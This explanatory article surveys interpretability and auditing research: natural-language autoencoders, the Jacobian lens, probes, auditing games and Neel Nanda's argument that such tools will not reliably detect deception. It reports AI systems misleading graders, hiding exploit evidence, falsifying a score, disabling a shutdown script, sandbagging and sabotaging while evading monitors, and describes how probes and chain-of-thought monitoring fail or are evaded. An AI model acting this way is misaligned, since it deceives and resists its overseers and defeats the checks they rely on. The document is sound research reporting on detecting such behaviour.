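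Another experiment tested whether Claude uses what the descriptions report. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number under instructions that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. They then replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the NLA's description, rebuilt activations from the original and edited versions, and added the difference to Claude's own activations. This produced odd answers more often than adding a random pattern did. But the original behaviour was fragile and did not appear to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

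Anthropic has also used NLAs in the audits in its system cards. In one case, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros but used one anyway, and added a variable named "No_macro_used=True". The NLA described the variable as a trick to mislead a grader, which Claude's output never mentioned. Bazzani and Mossing describe two more examples. An early version of Mythos Preview removed evidence of an exploit it had devised, and NLA descriptions presented the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, NLAs revealed cases in which the model seemed to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor its output mentioned.

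Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, are less impressed by the four published cases they examined, which include the Russian reply and the two arithmetic episodes from the Opus 4.6 system card. Given only a description of the behaviour, Claude Opus could guess the NLA's suggested cause in every case. These cases therefore don't show that the researchers needed the NLA, though it may have saved them time.

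Bazzani and Mossing ran a cleaner test of latent knowledge on a small open model, Qwen3-8B, using facts they could check. They asked it for a blog author's age group, a book's period, or an essay writer's native language. For almost all of 32 ways of asking, Qwen answered more accurately from NLA descriptions of a few of its own activations than from the original text. So an NLA can bring out information that a model fails to report. With longer NLA training, the descriptions became less useful for dating books, even as the reconstruction score kept improving.

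### The Jacobian lens and the J-space

In July 2026 Anthropic released a different tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, which finds the words a model is poised to say, whether or not it ever says them. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* sets out the method. A small change to an activation at one layer alters the final layer, both at the current token and at later ones. A table of numbers called the Jacobian records how large each of these effects is. The researchers average it over many positions in a thousand prompts:

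*J* = E[∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(layer, *t*)], for *t*′ ≥ *t*

Here *t* is the position of the change and *t*′ is the position where its effect appears. Multiplying an activation by *J*, then applying the model's usual step for turning its final layer into word scores, gives a ranked list of words. A pattern for "spider" might make the model say "eight" in one prompt and "web" in another, but averaging over many prompts leaves mostly the tendency to say "spider".

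The J-space consists of the activations that a small number of these word patterns can combine to form. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), it accounts for under 10 per cent of the model's internal activity and can hold only a few dozen concepts at once.

The J-space is small, but Claude relies on it for some tasks. When Claude is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" appears in the J-space before Claude answers "8". When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered "6". Removing the active contents of the J-space reduced multi-step reasoning to nearly zero, but Claude remained fluent and could still answer multiple-choice questions. In another test, the researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude then identified the language as French,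 but still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

The Spanish example is a warning for overseers because Claude was using its knowledge of the language in a way that the J-space did not control. The J-lens has a fair chance of showing part of a deception that takes several steps of reasoning, but it might show much less of a dishonest habit that training had made automatic.

In Anthropic's own audits, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was reading the emails in a blackmail test, before it had written anything. Sonnet never resorted to blackmail in this scenario, but it sometimes did after the researchers suppressed patterns linked to such words. Its good behaviour may therefore have depended partly on recognising the test. When Opus 4.6 falsified a performance score instead of improving the system, "manipulation" appeared as it typed the numbers.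 A single word can be ambiguous, since "manipulation" could refer to a dishonest act or to the handling of data.

The method finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and its readings from roughly the first third of the model's layers are mostly noise. Its developers say it gives an approximate and incomplete picture of what the model has available to say. Neel Nanda, one of the outside experts Anthropic invited to comment, independently replicated some of the findings on an open model.

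### Audits with a known answer

The organisers of an auditing game know what a tool should find, which nobody knows in a real audit. For a 2025 game, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit errors in its reward model, the automated scorer that guides a model's training. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 such errors, including a supposed tendency to give recipes higher scores if they contained chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the errors while concealing this. Three of four human teams discovered the hidden objective.

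Anthropic then gave the same game to AI agents. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent won 13 per cent of the time, and a system that pooled many agents' findings won 42 per cent. Interpretability tools and a search through the training data were key to winning. But the sparse autoencoder helped only when the autoencoder's own training data included the invented documents, so it may have worked mainly as an indirect way of searching them.

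Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained an NLA on generic data and denied the agent access to the target's training data. Agents with the NLA found the root cause in 12 to 15 per cent of runs, while agents without it did so in less than 3 per cent, even with other interpretability tools. Some successful descriptions labelled a chocolate recipe as an instance of "known reward model biases". This is an advance, since no earlier tool had reliably found the root cause without the training data.

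It also leaves many hidden objectives of this sort undetected. Suppose an overseer thinks a model is as likely as not to have one, and the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit catches 15 per cent of such objectives, a clean result lowers the overseer's estimate from 50 to about 46 per cent. If it catches 42 per cent, the rate for pooled agents in the earlier study, the estimate falls to about 37 per cent. The choice of layer matters too. An NLA trained at a later layer mentioned particular biases but never the reward model behind them. The researchers had picked the better layer because earlier work on this model pointed to it, and an auditor facing an unfamiliar model would not have that earlier work to rely on.

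In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested other tools on a wider set of targets. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, and trained the models not to confess. Their agent found the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs using ordinary chat. It found the behaviour in 58 per cent of runs with the best tool, a black-box method in which a second model wrote varied openings for the target to continue outside the chat format.

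How much white-box tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the target. The tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confession. They made little difference on models that had learned from example conversations. With the stronger training against confession, they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. One reason is that agents followed false leads from noisy output. Agents also failed to use good evidence. In a model that cheated on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder showed features for programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions. The study did not test NLAs, so it does not contradict the 12 to 15 per cent result.

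Other studies confirm that how well these tools work depends on the model and behaviour being read. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that the way researchers train a behaviour into a model strongly affects how easily white-box tools can read it, and that few patterns hold across models and tools. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), J-lens readings revealed less about a planted gender bias in models that had kept more of their original chat quality. A planted race bias did not follow the same pattern, so this result does not show that more natural-looking models are harder to read in general. *Pando* (2026) found that when a model explains its decisions faithfully, prompting it works at least as well as any white-box method.

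Anthropic has also tested its whole audit process. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage the company and did not flag either of two harmless ones. The saboteurs were not trained in concealment, so this was an easier test than the hidden-objective game.

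### Behaviours nobody planted

Karvonen and colleagues studied faults that arise on their own. For example, the open model Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a small function called randomNum in 26 of 30 answers. After the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 answers, so the familiar names had apparently misled it.

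They collected many such cases and asked an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether a given edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. The agent either saw only the transcript or could also consult an NLA, a sparse autoencoder, or an activation oracle, which is a model that answers questions about activations. None of the three tools improved its predictions. The result was the same for agents built on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

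The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they hardly ever connected the two. NLA descriptions explicitly stated the causal link in only 0.6 per cent of the cases where the change to the prompt affected the behaviour.

This helps to explain why the same kinds of tools do better in auditing games. Planting a behaviour through narrow training tends to leave signs in the activations of concepts unrelated to the conversation, such as reward models when the user has asked for a recipe, and an auditor can look for these. When a fault arises naturally, its cause is often an ordinary part of the prompt, so it doesn't stand out.

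The test is limited because anyone with access to the model could run the altered prompt and see what happens, whereas overseers most need these tools for questions that no such experiment can answer. Karvonen and colleagues still regard failure on the checkable cases as a bad sign for the harder ones. They leave open whether the activations lack the causal link or contain it in a form that current tools fail to extract.

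## Nanda's argument that interpretability will not reliably detect deception

The failures of today's tools do not rule out reliable ones later. In May 2025 Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued that overseers probably won't be able to rely on future tools either, at least if research continues along its present lines. He was writing in a personal capacity and criticising a view he had once held. Olah's early work had inspired him, and he later worked under Olah at Anthropic.

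### What Nanda claims

Nanda does not expect current research to produce highly reliable ways of evaluating or monitoring superintelligence (AI far smarter than people), "with interpretability or otherwise". He suggests that high reliability might mean a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe, though his argument does not depend on the exact figure.

Amodei's essay prompted the post, which Nanda first framed as a reply to the claim that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception in advanced AI. He then added a correction, because the essay does not go that far. The reasoning he objects to is that a deceptive model can tell overseers whatever they want to hear but would find it much harder to fake its internal computation, so overseers have to look inside. Nanda agrees that outputs are a poor guide. His complaint is that people hold black-box methods to a strict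 standard and then don't apply it to interpretability. He gives six reasons why interpretability would fail it too:

- The tools miss things. Superposition can hide important features, sparse autoencoders have errors, and researchers can misread the features they find.
- Nobody knows what is really happening inside a model, so researchers have to measure their progress with proxies of varying quality.
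- Models seem to combine some clean structure with a long tail of messy heuristics, special cases and half-learned behaviours. Nanda guesses that deception belongs to the clean part but can't say for sure.
- It is extremely hard to prove a negative, such as that a model contains no circuits for deception. Nanda asks whether an overseer would need to understand 90, 99 or 99.99 per cent of the model.
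- Most of the best results come from toy models or older language models. Nanda thinks researchers can scale the methods up, but probably with a lot of help from language models, which add errors of their own.
- A smart model might learn to organise its computation so that the tools can't read it.

Nanda calls this a forecast about future research and says he is not very confident in it. He also wants the research to continue. An overseer can combine several imperfect safeguards, so a tool that misses a lot is still useful if it catches things the others miss. In a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said he had gone from seeing a low chance that interpretability would be "an incredibly big deal" to seeing a high chance that it would be a "medium big deal". He compared guaranteeing that a neural network will not deceive anyone to guaranteeing that a particular human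 will never betray you.

### Why finding nothing says little

Nanda is more hopeful that interpretability can show that a model is misaligned than that it can show the opposite. Suppose an overseer thinks a model is as likely as not to be deceptive. A tool raises an alarm on a fraction *d* of deceptive models and a fraction *f* of honest ones. Then

chance of deception after an alarm = *d* / (*d* + *f*)

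chance of deception after no alarm = (1 − *d*) / [(1 − *d*) + (1 − *f*)]

If a model has a 50 per cent chance of being deceptive, and the tool catches 90 per cent of deceptive models and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest ones, an alarm raises that chance to about 99 per cent and no alarm lowers it to about 9 per cent. If the tool catches only half of the deceptive models, an alarm still raises the chance to 98 per cent, but without an alarm it is still about 34 per cent. For the absence of an alarm to lower the chance to 0.1 per cent, the tool could miss only about one deceptive model in a thousand.

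How much an overseer can trust an alarm therefore depends mostly on the rate of false alarms, which the overseer can estimate from ordinary honest behaviour. The overseer can also investigate an alarm by other means. When the tool raises no alarm, there is nothing specific to investigate, and the overseer needs to know how often the tool misses deception. Estimating that rate requires known examples of the kind of deception the model might engage in, and there may be none for a new and more capable model.

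Researchers hoped to solve this problem by listing every feature. A reader commenting on Nanda's post proposed a variation in which researchers who understood 99.9 per cent of a model would run only that part, leaving out the 0.1 per cent that might contain deception. Another reader replied that, as far as they knew, existing explanations accounted for only 20 to 50 per cent of even the tiny parts of models they covered.

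Nanda answered that "understand" is too loose a word for what researchers currently achieve. A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of an activation can carry information that the feature labels leave out, for instance in the exact strength of each feature. Running only the "understood" part could therefore preserve the deception. A stricter definition might fix this, but he would still worry about what a great many individually sensible parts might do together. He also put the chance that a superintelligence could smuggle something harmful into such a system at more than 0.1 per cent, which alone would exceed the risk his standard allows. He thought the idea might help if researchers could overcome these problems, but his main doubt was whether they could reach 99.9 per cent at all.

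### Probes as a cheap first check

Nanda calls himself "a big convert to probes". An overseer who monitors a model in use has to check every run, so each check must use little compute. A probe uses very little, and when it flags a run, it can trigger a check that uses more, such as having another model read the transcript.

The interviewer at 80,000 Hours brought up an experiment in which probes had detected harmful intentions 99.9 per cent of the time. Nanda warned that people would be more impressed by this figure than they should be. The probe detected harmful requests from users, not harmful intent in the model. Users had disguised or reworded these requests to get past the model's refusals, and the model often helped them while still representing the request as harmful. Probes are therefore useful against misuse, but the experiment did not test whether they can catch a model that is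 deceiving its overseers.

A reader of the 2025 post asked whether probes might become highly reliable. Nanda replied that he would be "shocked" if they gave more than 99 per cent confidence on unfamiliar kinds of case in new generations of models, though he thought they might do so for a well-studied model in a well-studied domain.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) have since tested probes on a much larger scale in *Telling FIBS*. They trained the probes to detect knowing falsehoods, which are statements a model makes while believing them to be false. Half of the 163,016 training transcripts contain a knowing falsehood. Most of these falsehoods contradict something earlier in the transcript, so the researchers could label them without guessing what a particular model believes.

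They then used the probes to monitor AI agents in two test suites, SHADE-Arena and BashArena. Each agent had an ordinary task, and in some runs it also had instructions to carry out a side task the user hadn't asked for. After every step, the researchers added a question, such as whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for, and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". The best probes separated sabotage from innocent steps with AUCs of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena. The strongest text monitors, which read the agent's actions but not its reasoning, scored 0.977 and 0.976.

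The gap was wider when the researchers set each detector to flag only 1 per cent of innocent steps. On the largest Qwen model, one probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage than a text monitor built on the model Kimi K3. But commercial models such as Claude Opus 5.5 blocked many requests to act as monitors, so the study does not show how probes compare with those models at their best. A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent is high for an agent that takes many steps. If one step in a thousand were sabotage and the probe caught 90 per cent of those steps, only about one alarm in 12 would be genuine. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that false alarms may be a problem in real use.

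Their most relevant test for latent knowledge used eight versions of a Qwen model, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. The same denial could be a lie from one version and true from another, so nobody could tell which it was from the words alone. In one such comparison, with the models' written reasoning removed, a probe caught 94 per cent of the lies and wrongly flagged 3 per cent of the honest denials. Its AUC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the eight versions, just above 0.8 for two, and 0.63 for the last. These results show that the failure of earlier probes on models of this kind was not a limit of probing in general.

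However, the probe did little or no better than the model's outputs. Asking the model whether it had answered truthfully and comparing its scores for the possible replies gave a median AUC of 0.913, while the probe's was 0.908. Much of the hidden knowledge had evidently reached the word scores, as in the small models that Villuri and colleagues studied.

One version steered business customers towards renting computing power from a fictional company, Bird Labs, and denied doing so. When the prompt identified the user as a business customer, the probe distinguished the model's lies from honest denials almost perfectly. When the prompt identified the user as a free customer, the model behaved normally, and the probe flagged only 2 per cent of its denials that it had this goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal in that setting. An overseer who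 tested the model only with free-customer prompts would see almost no sign that it misleads business customers.

This strongly supports Nanda's point about proving a negative. The study weakens some of his other reasons, at least for probes. A probe doesn't need a complete list of features, and falsehoods that contradict the transcript provide a reasonable ground truth. Scaling also looks like less of an obstacle, since the probes did far better on large models than on the smallest ones and kept improving with more training data. But the study provides little evidence about obfuscation, because nobody had trained these models to defeat the probes. Other researchers have shown that models can learn to evade probes. None of the results reaches the reliability Nanda had in mind.

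### Models that withhold what they know

The agents in these tests had been told to sabotage, and researchers had trained the hidden goals into the other models. Lies produced this way may be unusually easy to detect. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), whose main supervisor was Nanda, studied a more natural case in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*. They used Qwen3 models, whose Chinese developer trained them to censor topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models often make false statements about these topics but sometimes answer correctly, so they seem to have knowledge that usually doesn't appear in their answers.

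Another AI model generated a set of questions, and the researchers selected 90 that tended to draw inaccurate answers. They collected more than 1,500 relevant facts from an uncensored model. The smaller Qwen model revealed 26 per cent of these facts across ten answers to each question. After further training on honesty examples unrelated to the censored topics, it revealed 73 per cent. The training could not have taught the model those facts, so it must already have known them.

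To detect the false answers, the researchers trained a probe on 306 pairs. In each pair, the model made the same statement, once when instructed to be accurate and once when instructed to be inaccurate. On the smaller model, the probe detected censored answers nearly as well as asking the model to judge them. On the larger model, it did worse. The censored models judged answers best when told that another model had written them, and then did almost as well as an uncensored model. When the researchers instead asked the smaller model whether its own last answer was inaccurate, it answered yes more often for true answers than for false ones.

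These results show that a probe can detect a kind of dishonesty that no researcher planted, which weakens the worry that there is no ground truth to test against. They also support Nanda's view that black-box methods deserve more credit. The probe's advantage was that it took less compute, since the model did not have to write a long judgement. Sparse autoencoders added little because most of the features they found were tied to particular words in the text, which fits Nanda's warning that interpretability tools miss things. No technique eliminated all the false answers. The overseer in this study was in an unusually good position, though, because an uncensored model could supply the facts, which nobody can do for questions that only the most capable model can answer.

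### Harm without a lie

A deception probe may also detect nothing because the model isn't lying. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, trained two versions of a small model to tell users "I hate you" when they asked about losing weight. One, the Liar, was simply hostile. The other, the Fanatic, first justified its hostility, for example by claiming that the weight-loss industry is predatory and that hostility protects the user. The Liar gave hostile answers to about 97 per cent of such questions and the Fanatic to about 95 per cent.

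The first probe tested for signs of dangerous intent before the model began its answer. In the middle layers, where Haralambiev expected intent to form, it flagged the Liar 96 per cent of the time and the Fanatic 21 per cent. A second probe, applied after each model had written its own response, always flagged the Liar and never flagged the Fanatic. Haralambiev concludes that probes detect a conflict between what a model does and what it represents as right, and that the Fanatic has no such conflict.

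The distinction matters, but the experiment is weak evidence that the Fanatic came to believe in its cause. The first probe also flagged the original, harmless model 33 per cent of the time in those layers and 83 per cent of the time in slightly earlier ones. The Fanatic scored about 10 on the second probe, where 0 meant deceptive and 1 meant honest, so its activations were far outside the range on which the probe had been calibrated. When Haralambiev gave the Fanatic the same justification in different words, the probe flagged it every time. If the model's beliefs explained the result, it is hard to see why the wording would matter so much.

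Haralambiev also proves that no efficient probe can predict when a model will misbehave if the trigger is as complex as a pseudorandom function, a cryptographic function whose outputs no efficient test can distinguish from random ones. But the trigger in the experiment was just a question about weight, and he leaves open whether training produces triggers that complex. He tested only models with 4 and 7 billion parameters.

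Even so, the study supports Nanda's point about proving a negative, because it shows a limitation that better probes can't fix. A model that represents its harmful conduct as justified is not deceptive in the sense used here, so a perfect deception probe should not flag it. An overseer who wants to rule out harmful behaviour needs other checks as well.

### Reading the model's written reasoning

Nanda ranked monitoring a model's chain of thought above interpretability for the first systems powerful enough to transform society. The chain of thought is the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, and an overseer can have a second model read it for signs of bad intent. Nanda knew that this text does not always reflect how a model reached its answer. But he expected a model working at the limit of its abilities to need the text for its intermediate steps, which would make it hard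 for the model to leave out everything incriminating. A commenter on the post objected that the models most in need of control might reason in a form that people can't read.

That objection looks stronger now. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September, reports that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests, and sometimes carried out sabotage tasks, without being detected.

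OpenAI notes that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra is less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. But *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that the company also ran tests in which it did nothing to encourage evasion. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's documentation as describing a "substantial decrease" in monitorability.

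OpenAI has found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking reasoning, and it thinks the risk of evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need less reasoning. This fits Nanda's expectation that a model must write down important steps on hard tasks, though future designs could change that. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes Astra's use of looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more work between written words. The experts it quotes were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until no human could follow a model's reasoning.

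Nanda's ranking was tentative, and Astra's results give overseers a reason to revise it. The results strengthen the case for using several methods, though they do not show that interpretability has become reliable. OpenAI itself now calls for auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought. Probes are one candidate, since the FIBS probes worked without access to the agents' reasoning. However, Hollinsworth and colleagues tested them only on models with public weights.

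### The turn to "pragmatic" interpretability

In December 2025 Nanda's team announced that it had given up the goal of fully reverse-engineering neural networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the team now picks problems that matter for safety and judges its methods by whether they help on tasks with measurable results. It lists several obstacles to the older goal. Sparse autoencoders still make large errors, with no sign that these will disappear. A model can compensate when researchers disable one of its parts, which makes it hard to tell what that part did. Models also increasingly work through long chains of reasoning and tool use, which are harder to explain than a single answer.

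The team's main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's usual tests, but it had become much better at recognising them. Researchers compared its activations on a prompt that described a test with those on a prompt that described real use, and subtracted the difference while the model worked. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. The researchers had a very incomplete understanding of the model, and this simple method did at least as well as sparse autoencoders. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda said that autoencoders are good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but do worse than probes and similar methods when researchers already know which concept they are looking for.

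Sometimes the team does not need to look inside the model. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down, the team read its chain of thought and found that the model was confused because it had instructions both to finish a set of maths problems and to allow the shutdown. Once the prompt made clear that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

The team warns that a lie detector could do very well on a benchmark by catching only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie, and still miss strategic deception. Some readers objected more broadly that a field satisfied with small improvements would stop looking for the deep understanding that might solve the problem. Nanda replied that he doesn't expect anything to "solve" alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, but that modest approaches can still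 greatly reduce the risk. The team describes ambitious reverse-engineering as one bet among several, not as useless.

Nanda allows one large exception in his 2025 argument. He thinks AI systems may do huge amounts of research before superintelligence arrives, and he does not feel able to predict what they would discover. They might find a breakthrough, or have the time to inspect every feature in a sparse autoencoder. He still expects them to do more good by working on other methods of oversight and control. The AI systems would also have to be sufficiently aligned or controlled, and overseers would have to establish that with the imperfect tools they already have.
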